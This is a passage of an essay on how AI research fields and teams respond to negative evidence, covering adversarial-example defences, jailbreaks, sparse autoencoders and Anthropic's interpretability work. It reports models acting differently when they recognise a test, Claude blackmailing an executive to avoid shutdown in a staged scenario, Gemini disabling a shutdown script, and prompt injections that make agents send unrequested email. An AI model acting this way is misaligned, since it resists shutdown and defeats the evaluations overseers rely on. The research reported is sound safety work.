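Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences. Most of the designers had attempted adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, but their attacks were too weak. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, wrote in a blog post, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), that he had expected undeniable progress. He found that people were trying harder to test their own work, but that the defences still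 failed for the same reason as before. Some researchers argued at length that they had avoided obfuscated gradients when they had not.

Reviewers were still missing more basic mistakes in 2023 and 2024. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) examined a paper accepted at a top security conference. It claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square, and a model choosing among ten digits can then be right no more than 10% of the time. The previous year's conference had accepted a paper with results for changes of 2.5 on the same scale, where a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. Carlini broke the 2024 defence by changing one line of code, then broke two successive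 repairs just as easily.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) takes a more favourable view, crediting the guidelines from Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. It gives no count, and its claim is compatible with Carlini's examples, since a conference can accept a paper that few people later take up.

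### Why the two criticisms call for different responses

The value of a year spent on defences is roughly the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. The broken defences lowered the chance of success, and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues lowered its value. A researcher who accepts only the evidence about testing should keep working on defences and test them more carefully, while one who accepts the argument about relevance should choose another problem, even if a perfect defence is within reach.

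Carlini took the first of these positions. He wrote in 2020 that he believed in the research direction and wanted people to pursue it properly, and by 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defences. His persistence is hard to attribute to inertia, because he had produced much of the adverse evidence and knew it better than almost anyone.

By the summer of 2018, the two criticisms together came close to a decisive finding for researchers whose only aim was to secure real systems, but not for those who wanted to know why neural networks behave so differently from human vision. Much of the field claimed to be securing real systems, but its research made more sense as an attempt to understand this difference, which made it easy to continue after the evidence changed.

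### How much research continued

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, gives its length as more than 1,000 papers. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that the list had 13,697 papers when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025. A research group at Waseda has continued the list, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

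The list grew by an average of about 180 papers a month between late 2019 and September 2025, and its continuation has grown by about 244 a month. These figures show no sign that research on adversarial examples has slowed.

However, the totals are a poor measure of research on norm-bounded adversarial examples. Carlini described his list as unfiltered, and it includes attacks on language models. The later papers were selected by a classifier that Waseda University trained to recognise papers similar to those on the original list. It accepts any paper that scores at least 40%, so the continuation also includes work on poisoned training data, stolen models and malicious instructions to AI agents. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore reflect the change in method.

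Nobody seems to have published the norm-bounded share of papers for each year, but titles allow a rough estimate for one month. The continuation lists 226 papers for August 2026, sorted by score. Among the first 145, about 30 to 40 appear to concern small changes to images or similar data, while about 65 concern language models, vision-language models, or image generators. Papers on small changes are rarer lower in the list, making up about one in nine of the last 45 of those 145. If that rate holds for the remaining 81, about 40 to 50 of the month's papers, or roughly a fifth, concern small changes.

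This estimate could easily be off by a third in either direction, because titles rarely state the limit on the attacker and one month may be unusual. But even if every paper on Carlini's list in November 2019 had been about small changes, 45 papers a month would match that total in about two years. The old agenda's share of the field has probably fallen a good deal since 2018, but there is little sign that it produces fewer papers.

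Defence research in particular was slow to change. In May 2024, nearly six years after the critique, *Position Paper* observed that work on defences still focused mainly on a single type of attack, such as perturbations bounded in the L2 or L∞ norm. The paper argues for preparing models against several kinds of attack at once.

### What the publication routine rewards

Carlini attributed the stream of broken defences to how conferences select papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, were each receiving fifty to a hundred submissions on defences at the time. Testing a defence takes specialised skill, checking someone else's test is harder still, and too few reviewers could do it.

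With so many submissions, some will miss expert review by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 95% chance of reaching at least one reviewer who can judge it. With 50 papers, the chance that all of them reach such a reviewer is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and with 100 papers it is less than 1%. A conference could therefore review most papers well and still accept a few broken defences every year. Later researchers may then try to beat the inflated scores of those defences.

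Authors had little reason to test their own defences thoroughly. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini argued that strong attacks take time, and that few people will find the time when a successful attack would leave them with a paper they can't publish. He did not accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly.

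He also thought that reviewers favoured defences with sweeping claims. As far as he could tell, they accepted a defence only if it claimed to work against every kind of attacker, preferably with very high accuracy, and kept rejecting good papers that protected against a narrower, clearly described attacker. This is one researcher's impression, but if he is right, it largely explains why the critique had so little effect. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for papers that start from a particular system and the attackers it really faces, and authors who followed that advice would have had a harder time with reviewers.

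Benchmarks have a similar effect. Researchers widely use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to rank defences (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*). A shared test makes results comparable and catches many weak defences. But Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, cannot be fully automated. A defence can therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail against an adaptive attack.

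Doctoral students probably feel these pressures most. They have a few years to publish several papers, and a problem with ready-made data, attacks and competing methods lets them start the next paper as soon as they finish the last. A student who wanted to defend a real content filter would need access to the filter, evidence about the people who try to evade it, and a measure of success that reviewers would accept. Getting these could take much of a doctorate before there was any result to publish. Established researchers have more freedom, but they depend on their students' papers and have to teach methods that will help those students find jobs.

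### The case for continuing

The simplest argument for the agenda is that an attacker who can alter a picture freely can also alter it slightly, so a model that fails under slight changes isn't secure against that attacker. Resistance to small changes is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The argument is sound and supports starting with small changes, but it doesn't justify years of defences that achieve this resistance by making the model worse at ordinary pictures.

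The practical value of this research depends on whether defences against small changes also help against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues thought in 2018 that they did not, because the best defences were trained directly on the measure used to limit those changes. Mangal and colleagues disagree, citing later studies in which resistance to small changes also improved resistance to some other kinds. They also say that methods for small changes can handle rotation, for example, by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel. Both sides may be right about different attacks, but neither shows that the benefit extends to the large, deliberate changes in the table above.

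Mangal and colleagues base most of their case on certification, which replaces testing with proof. A certified defence guarantees that no change to a given picture within the limit can alter its label, whatever attack anyone invents later. One approach limits how fast the model's scores can change as the picture changes. If moving the picture by a distance d can change each label's score by at most K × d, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2 × K × d. With a K of 1, a limit of 0.4 and a gap of 0.9, an attacker can shrink the gap by at most 0.8, so the label cannot change.

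The share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and that are also certified is a lower bound on its accuracy against any norm-bounded attacker, apart from sampling error. This guarantee assumes that pictures with different correct labels are at least twice the norm limit apart, so that no altered picture could reasonably have either label.

Proving exactly whether a general network withstands all norm-bounded changes to an input is computationally infeasible for large models. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for checking a network after training could take up to five minutes per image, even for a small network, and left at least a fifth of the images undecided. They therefore favour building the guarantee into training. Faster methods can then check each image as it arrives, and the system can reject images that fail or pass them to a person.

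Certification answers Athalye and colleagues well, because no new attack can invalidate a correct proof. It does much less to answer Gilmer and colleagues, because the proof covers only the attacker they considered unrealistic. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the practical impact of the research remains unclear, that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, and that few people have adopted certified defences. Several of them develop such defences, so they have a stake in whether the research has practical impact.

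They also list scientific benefits. Studies have linked resistance to small changes with better transfer to new tasks and decisions that are easier to interpret. A change that means nothing to a person but alters the label is evidence that the model relies on something other than the object in the picture, which is worth understanding even if criminals never exploit it. For researchers with that aim, persisting with the agenda looks justified. That justification does not extend to a new defence that cites security, follows the 2018 rules and does not explain who would attack in that way.

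### The move to language models

By 2023 researchers had found that adding a string of gibberish to a request could get ChatGPT to produce content that its developers had trained it to refuse. Such attacks, called jailbreaks, became a major subject for people who had studied adversarial examples, including Carlini and Tramèr. They and their co-authors argue in *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper for ICML 2026, that research on attacks against language models is making even less measurable progress than the earlier work on images, where making models resist small changes is still a largely unsolved problem.

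Their first reason is that the new problems are harder to define. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker may submit any text. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made the image problem trivial. Attacks are also harder to find. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so a search can't adjust it by tiny amounts as it can a pixel, and people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Defenders therefore have no reliable way to search for the worst case.

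Evaluation has become less certain too. Researchers commonly use one language model to judge whether another's answer is harmful, and many of these judges classify any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Rando and colleagues point to several new defences whose first evaluations overstated their strength, as happened repeatedly with defences for images.

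They also set out an opposing view, that the field looks less successful because it has finally taken on real security problems. This view has some merit, since millions of people use language models and attackers do try to make them misbehave. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read, perhaps to make it send an email that its user never asked for. The attacker, the system and the harm are easy to identify, and it doesn't matter whether the text looks natural. Prompt injection is much closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted than a photograph with invisible noise.

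The timing nevertheless suggests that the field moved mainly because it had a new object of study. If the critique had caused the move, researchers would probably have turned to realistic attacks on image systems in 2018 and 2019, when the critique was new and image classifiers were still the main target. Some did, but most researchers working on defences kept the old rules, and the large shift came only when chatbots were widely available. Carlini gave a similar account in 2024, saying that the world had moved on while the field was still stuck on its toy problems, and that researchers now had to solve harder ones as well.

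In their ICML paper, Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to advance scientific understanding, and ask reviewers to judge each paper by that aim. Gilmer and colleagues had made nearly the same request eight years earlier. The repetition is further evidence that the critique did not lead the field to change its subject.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, well-defined problems, such as small changes to images. They argue that if researchers can't solve a carefully limited problem, they have little hope of solving a vague one. That is reasonable advice for measuring progress, but failing at the limited problem doesn't always make the practical one hopeless. A company can protect a deployed system by restricting what it may do or by monitoring its use, neither of which requires a model that resists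 every input. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection have reduced harm, but warn that these layers make a system harder for outsiders to test.

Strong evidence against the field's testing appeared in February 2018, and strong evidence against its relevance in July 2018. A field has no one who could make an internal decision or public announcement, so there is neither to assign a date to. By August 2026, judging by titles, papers on language, multimodal and generative models outnumbered those on small changes to inputs by nearly two to one among the highest-scoring entries in Waseda University's list. If that means most of the field's effort had moved, the reallocation lag was at most about eight years. It may have been several years shorter, since there are no comparable figures for earlier dates. Many of the new papers may have come from newcomers, as in the life-science subfields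 that had lost a leader, rather than from people who moved over from images.

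## Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders

A company team, unlike an academic field, has a leader who can change its agenda. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority. By the end of November it had also dropped the larger goal behind them, which was to reverse-engineer models completely.

### What an SAE does

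As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Few of these numbers mean anything alone, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find such directions without labels.

Let x be one of these lists, with n numbers in it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard equations:

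- f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns x into f, a list of feature values much longer than x. The function σ sets every value below a threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes the loss, which is the squared error of the approximation plus λ times the number of active features. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features and a less accurate approximation.

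The loss does not measure whether a person can understand the features. The method relies on a guess that meaningful concepts matter only occasionally. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A model may know about the 80,000 Hours podcast, but that knowledge is irrelevant to almost everything the model reads. A direction that occasionally matters a great deal, and otherwise not at all, is therefore a good candidate for a concept. People still have to work out which concept it is from the text that activates it.

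Two papers in 2023, one of them from Anthropic, showed that this often worked. In a tiny model, Anthropic's researchers found three separate features for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Nanda said he would not have expected any of them. If the method worked as well on large models, it might turn their activity into a readable list of concepts. In a progress update in April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

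Later that year the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Nanda estimated that building it took about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of storage and as much computing as training GPT-3, which was a lot for interpretability research.

The team could measure how accurately its SAEs reproduced a model's activity, but it did not know how accurate they needed to be for any practical purpose. Nanda later said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024. He described his changing reasons in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research. He had first hoped that the right SAE would decipher a model perfectly, but came to think this was hopeless. His "next rationalization" was that a flawed SAE might still help with real tasks. An agenda can survive for a long time if its supporters replace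 each failed justification with another. In this case, the team ran an experiment that could show whether the new justification was wrong.

### The test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when the prompts contained a jailbreak. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

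The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The SAE probes did the same with a small number, k, of the SAE's features:

- linear probe: score = w · x + b
- SAE probe: score = v · f_k + c.

Here f_k contains the values of the k chosen features, and training sets the weights w and v and the constants b and c. Because a linear probe can use every number in x, it may learn accidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. The team therefore expected linear probes to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones.

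The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set 3,850. The out-of-distribution prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. The training jailbreaks included role-play instructions and a string of gibberish. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words.

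The team scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

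The figure of 20 comes from the summary of the results. In the detailed account, five features were enough to close most of the gap, though a small gap generally remained. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment suggested that the SAEs were losing relevant information. The team trained linear probes on x̂, the SAE's approximation of x, instead of on x itself. The score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on out-of-distribution prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned version.

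SAEs did help the team prepare the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference and similar ones before training the probes. Removing them made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same false cues and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problems without SAEs, given more time.

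### What the other studies added

The team called its results disheartening but said they did not justify a pivot on their own. It couldn't tell why the SAE probes had done worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have isolated it. Or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, and better training might fix that.

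Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the pattern across several studies. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. SAE probes did better only rarely, when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. This made it less likely that Smith's team had simply chosen an unsuitable task. Farrell and colleagues had poor results using SAEs for unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model), as did Wu and colleagues for steering. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting the misuse of biology.

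Researchers were also finding faults in the features themselves. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda used the word "elephant" to explain one fault, called feature absorption. A model may represent both that a word is "elephant" and that it starts with E. Training rewards an SAE for having fewer active features, and the word "elephant" always starts with E, so the "elephant" feature can carry both facts. The "starts with E" feature then stands for "starts with E but is not 'elephant'", a concept that almost no one would look for. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces this fault substantially, but SAE features had other faults too.

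The few successes that included a fair comparison mostly involved simple or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They planned to study models trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models.

### Whether the test was fair to SAEs

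Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was stronger evidence about interpretability in general than about SAEs. In his view, it tested whether classifiers are more reliable when they depend on a few understandable concepts. Even if an SAE broke down a model's activity perfectly, a probe using a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier involves no understanding of the model, so its success should lower the value people give to interpretability as a whole.

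The team had partly conceded the point in its post, where it admitted that it was confused about whether even an ideal SAE should win this test. In reply to Marks, it said the probing result was only one reason for its change of view and that its members disagreed about how much weight to give that result. It also maintained that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap counted against them whatever the cause.

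Marks's argument about what the experiment could show is convincing, but it is a weak reason to stay with SAEs. If he is right, the evidence supports moving further away from them, towards methods that don't look inside the model. He still saw a use for SAEs where researchers know about a false cue but have no labelled data to isolate it. His example was a classifier that relied on gender when sorting biographies. His group had used SAE features to remove the influence of gender, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident in the method, but he thought the general argument still held.

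The case for SAEs is stronger in exploration. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, several teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and a team with access to an SAE won. SAEs also did better than established methods at suggesting why readers click on some headlines and not others. In both tasks, people didn't know in advance what to look for, so they couldn't have trained a probe to find it.

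The hidden-goal result is less impressive than it first appears. Marks later found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, and Nanda pointed out that interpretability researchers had spent a year getting good at SAEs but had made no such effort with methods based only on a model's behaviour. SAEs remain useful for generating hypotheses, but researchers have not yet given simpler methods an equal trial on the same task. This justifies keeping SAEs as a tool and studying their use in exploration, but it is a much weaker reason for a team to make improving them its main goal.

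### The change to pragmatic interpretability

At the end of November 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change: over the previous year, it had pivoted from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It did so partly because it was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, both its own and other people's. The team also found that newer models behaved in ways worth studying directly, and that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models acting over many steps.

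The main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it could recognise the tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. The rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although in 2024 Google DeepMind's team would have predicted that SAEs would make such work easier. The subtraction itself might have encouraged bad behaviour, but the team considered this unlikely.

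The team now tries to connect each project to a proxy task, an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Finding a hidden goal is one example. Reducing the error of an SAE's approximation does not qualify, because the team could not say which safety goal a smaller error would advance. A proxy can still mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a test full of them but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

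For exploratory work, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. A project that reaches its time limit without a proxy task should get at most one extension of fixed length. This resembles a kill criterion, a result or date set in advance at which a project stops unless someone makes a fresh case for it. A time limit alone would probably not have ended the SAE work of 2024, because the team kept finding designs with better scores. The team also needed a way to measure whether better scores were useful.

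Researchers are also supposed to try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team traced this to confusion over conflicting instructions by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to analyze its internal activity. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

Critics of the pivot argue that short projects with measurable results will miss fundamental discoveries. The team accepts that they might be right and reports internal disagreement about how much curiosity-driven work to do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post, goes further and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. But a practical test can also measure understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model behaves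 a certain way should be able to predict what happens when someone changes the prompt.

### Identity, skills and hiring

The team addressed the question of its identity by widening the scope of its work while keeping its staff together. It had focused on work that both used a model's internals and aimed at understanding, but it now accepts work that does either. This includes using internal activity to control a model, even if nobody understands the result, and reading a model's written reasoning.

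Nanda argues that interpretability researchers should choose problems according to their comparative advantage, meaning the work they can do better than other safety researchers. He includes skill with model internals, experience of investigating strange behaviour in depth, and knowledge of the many ways such investigations go wrong. These skills are useful with or without sparse autoencoders, so the team could change its agenda without treating people's experience as worthless. Researchers could also use "comparative advantage" to justify choosing problems that suit their tools, so it matters that the team compares its tools with simpler ones.

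Personal taste was another obstacle. Nanda told Clymer that he had wanted pure and principled techniques, and so had neglected cruder ones that might have worked. The team sees the same preference for elaborate methods across interpretability, including in itself. It denies changing direction to prove its usefulness to Google, saying it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. Outsiders can't check this, but critics outside the large AI companies had recommended much the same approach.

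The team has written much more about its methods than about its staffing, so the effect of hiring is hard to judge. The six people who wrote the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a later collection of SAEs, had all signed the March post, so at least part of the group stayed together after the decision. This differs from the life-science subfields where outsiders brought new ideas after a leader died. Nanda also mentors about eight trainees every six months through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. These short placements let him start new topics without recruiting permanent specialists for each.

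He thought his most recent trainees were notably more productive, and guessed that language models were the reason. He also thought these tools currently help people who are new to a field more than they help experts. If that is right, they should make it easier for researchers to switch to a new area, but this is one mentor's impression, and he allowed that the trainees might simply have been very good.

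Compute was probably less of an obstacle to changing direction than it would be in other kinds of AI research, because most interpretability projects need little of it apart from training SAEs. The team could leave the agenda without abandoning a large machine or a half-finished model.

### The SAEs released after the decision

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the team announced its pivot, the company released its largest set of SAEs to date. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, more than five times Nanda's figure for the first collection, and training over a trillion parameters in total. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models and includes related tools such as transcoders, which approximate a computation inside the model instead of its activity at one point.

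The team saw no contradiction. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs is a lower priority and says the team hopes others will find the tools useful. This is consistent with its position in March, when it kept SAEs in its toolkit and described the high initial cost of training them as an obstacle. A company can train such a collection once for everyone, which few outside groups could afford to do.

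However, the project involved research as well as building tools. McDougall and colleagues describe greater engineering difficulties than in the first release, and a new way to start training SAEs that span several layers. Improving SAE training is close to the work the team had said it would do less of. The release also made it easier for other researchers to keep working on a method in which the team thought the field had invested too much.

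The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, six months after the March decision. A project of this size may well have begun before then, in which case finishing it could have been sensible, since much of the work would already have been done and the rest would produce something other people could use. If the team started it after March, the reason must be its value to others, and the paper does cite a surge of recent work with SAEs. Either way, the release shows that a group can continue to put substantial resources into an old method after it has sincerely changed its priorities.

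The first strong evidence against SAEs came from the steering and probing studies of early 2025. The team made its internal decision by March, when it first announced the change publicly. In his later conversation with Clymer, Nanda answered "Basically" when asked whether the team had given up on SAEs. One of the researchers commented under the March post that he had already moved mostly to other work after the initial experiments. By July the team had finished its study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and in November it said it had already made the wider pivot. If most of its effort had moved by then, the reallocation lag was at most about ten months. It may have been much shorter, but Gemma Scope 2 makes it hard to date the shift to a particular month.

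Inertia here is measured from when the evidence became strong. The DeepMind team regrets the earlier period, when it was improving a score without knowing what the score meant. Some critics had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the outcome was foreseeable. Their doubts were a good reason to run practical tests sooner, but they could not replace the results.

### Whether the wider field followed

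Nanda wanted other researchers to change direction too, and said he had made the March post slightly provocative for that reason. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the field had "corrected a fair bit". But he also co-wrote the September paper that described a surge in work using SAEs. Both statements can be true if fewer people were trying to improve SAEs and more were using them to investigate models, which is roughly the change he had asked for.

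A count of papers would not distinguish these two kinds of work, and the result would depend on whether it included transcoders and other close relatives of SAEs. Smith and colleagues had warned in March that these methods were unlikely to be transformative either, so a researcher who switched from SAEs to transcoders would have kept largely the same agenda. Anthropic, whose approach Nanda described as closer to complete understanding than his own, made a different decision about its research goals.

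Work on improving SAEs also continued after March 2025, even inside the team. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with the Matryoshka method and added a penalty for features that activate too often. Such changes may make SAEs more useful for exploring a model, but they do not overturn the team's conclusion that simpler methods are usually better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control.

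## Public research goals at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2025, about a month after Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority, Anthropic set itself a public deadline for interpretability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had helped to make SAEs popular, so the negative results mattered as much to it as to anyone. A public deadline makes a research agenda harder to abandon, but it also lets outsiders know when to check the results.

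### The goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Nobody has a complete list of the problems a model can have, so it is unclear what would count as "most" of them. Amodei did not define "reliably" or say whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2027. He also did not specify an amount of staff or computing power, whereas OpenAI had earlier pledged a fifth of its compute to a safety team.

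In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. That would be between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal must therefore be more modest, but he did not say by how much.

The main text presents SAEs as the breakthrough that let Anthropic find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and does not discuss the negative results on them. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be about 3% at best. He acknowledged a gap between such discoveries and practical value. His evidence that the gap was closing was apparently the hidden-goal experiment by Marks and colleagues.

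### How a deadline changes the decision to leave

Amodei also used the essay to recruit. He said it was an ideal time to join the field, advertised jobs on Anthropic's team and urged rival companies to invest more. If Anthropic later dropped the goal, it would have to explain itself to people who had changed their plans because of the essay. The press also simplified what he had promised. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the goal accurately the day after the essay appeared, but the headline suggests a goal much closer to complete understanding.

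To include this pressure in the earlier decision rule, let R be the reputational harm from leaving, in researcher-years per person. The value of staying doesn't change, but the value of switching becomes v_new × (T − s) − R.

The earlier example valued a year on the old agenda at 0.6 and a year on the new one at 1.0, with half a year needed to switch. With those numbers, an R of 0.3 raises the break-even point from 1.25 years to 2 years. With three years left, staying is better for the organisation if R is above 0.7.

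If a company abandons a public research goal, people will rely less on its next promise. That is a good reason to keep the goal, because safety policy at AI companies depends heavily on such promises. Avoiding embarrassment protects the company's leaders but does not reduce risk, so a company that keeps a poor agenda for that reason is showing inertia.

A deadline gives a company some reason to leave, because a company that stays and visibly fails also loses credibility. If M is the reputational loss from a visible failure and q is the chance of one, the net reputational loss from leaving is R − q × M. If R is 0.3, M is 0.4 and q is 75%, the net loss is zero, and the public goal no longer gives the company a reason to stay. If vague wording reduces q to 25%, the net loss is 0.2 and the break-even point is 1.75 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vague goal can give a company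 more reason to stay than a precise one.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic kept using SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, calls them a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. Researchers typically find a conversation in which Claude behaves worryingly, then look for the features that were active in it. This is awkward because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature values, and many features only concern syntax or word choice.

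Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to fix this by averaging a model's activity over a whole message before training an SAE on it. A Claude judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the message 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for picking the right message out of a set of ten, with a success rate of 74%, compared with 95% for ordinary features. Some work on improving SAEs therefore continued more than a year after the negative results.

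Anthropic's larger publications in 2026 introduced other methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One model turns a list of numbers from inside Claude (h) into a written description (z), and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training minimizes the error:

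loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR is the model that turns text back into numbers. The result is a description in ordinary language, whereas someone has to work out what each SAE feature means. Kantamneni had earlier led the study that found that SAE probes rarely outperformed ordinary ones, so people who knew the negative evidence well were helping to choose Anthropic's methods.

The new method has the same possible weakness as SAEs, because its training rewards accurate reproduction, not truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative on five tests as reproduction improved, although on one test accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that anyone needs the method. The descriptions also make a substantial number of false claims about the text the model is reading,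 though they usually get its theme right.

The method was more convincing in Anthropic's pre-release audits, where it helped explain a real fault in a commercial model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. Researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples but not the answers. They later found such examples in the training data, which independently confirmed the explanation.

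Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden goal. AI agents using the new method found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents using the comparison tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. This strengthens the case for interpretability, because searching the training data had been a good alternative in the original experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a cheaper technique in July, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, now or later in the text:

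- J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
- scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

The list h is the activity at one layer, and h_final is the activity at the last layer. The matrix J records how a small change in h affects h_final, averaged over 1,000 texts. W is the part of the model that converts its final activity into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then read the words with the highest probabilities. They don't need labelled examples or an SAE.

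Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the top results. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. An audit based on behaviour alone would have missed the model's tendency to blackmail.

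With the hidden-goal model, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, but never in a version without the goal. However, the researchers already knew the goal and which words to count, while auditors of a new model would have to notice the important words themselves. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that misaligned reasoning may bypass the part of the model's activity that the lens reads, that some results make no sense, and that the lens can identify only concepts named by a single token (a word or part of a word).

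### Whether the goal or the results kept Anthropic on course

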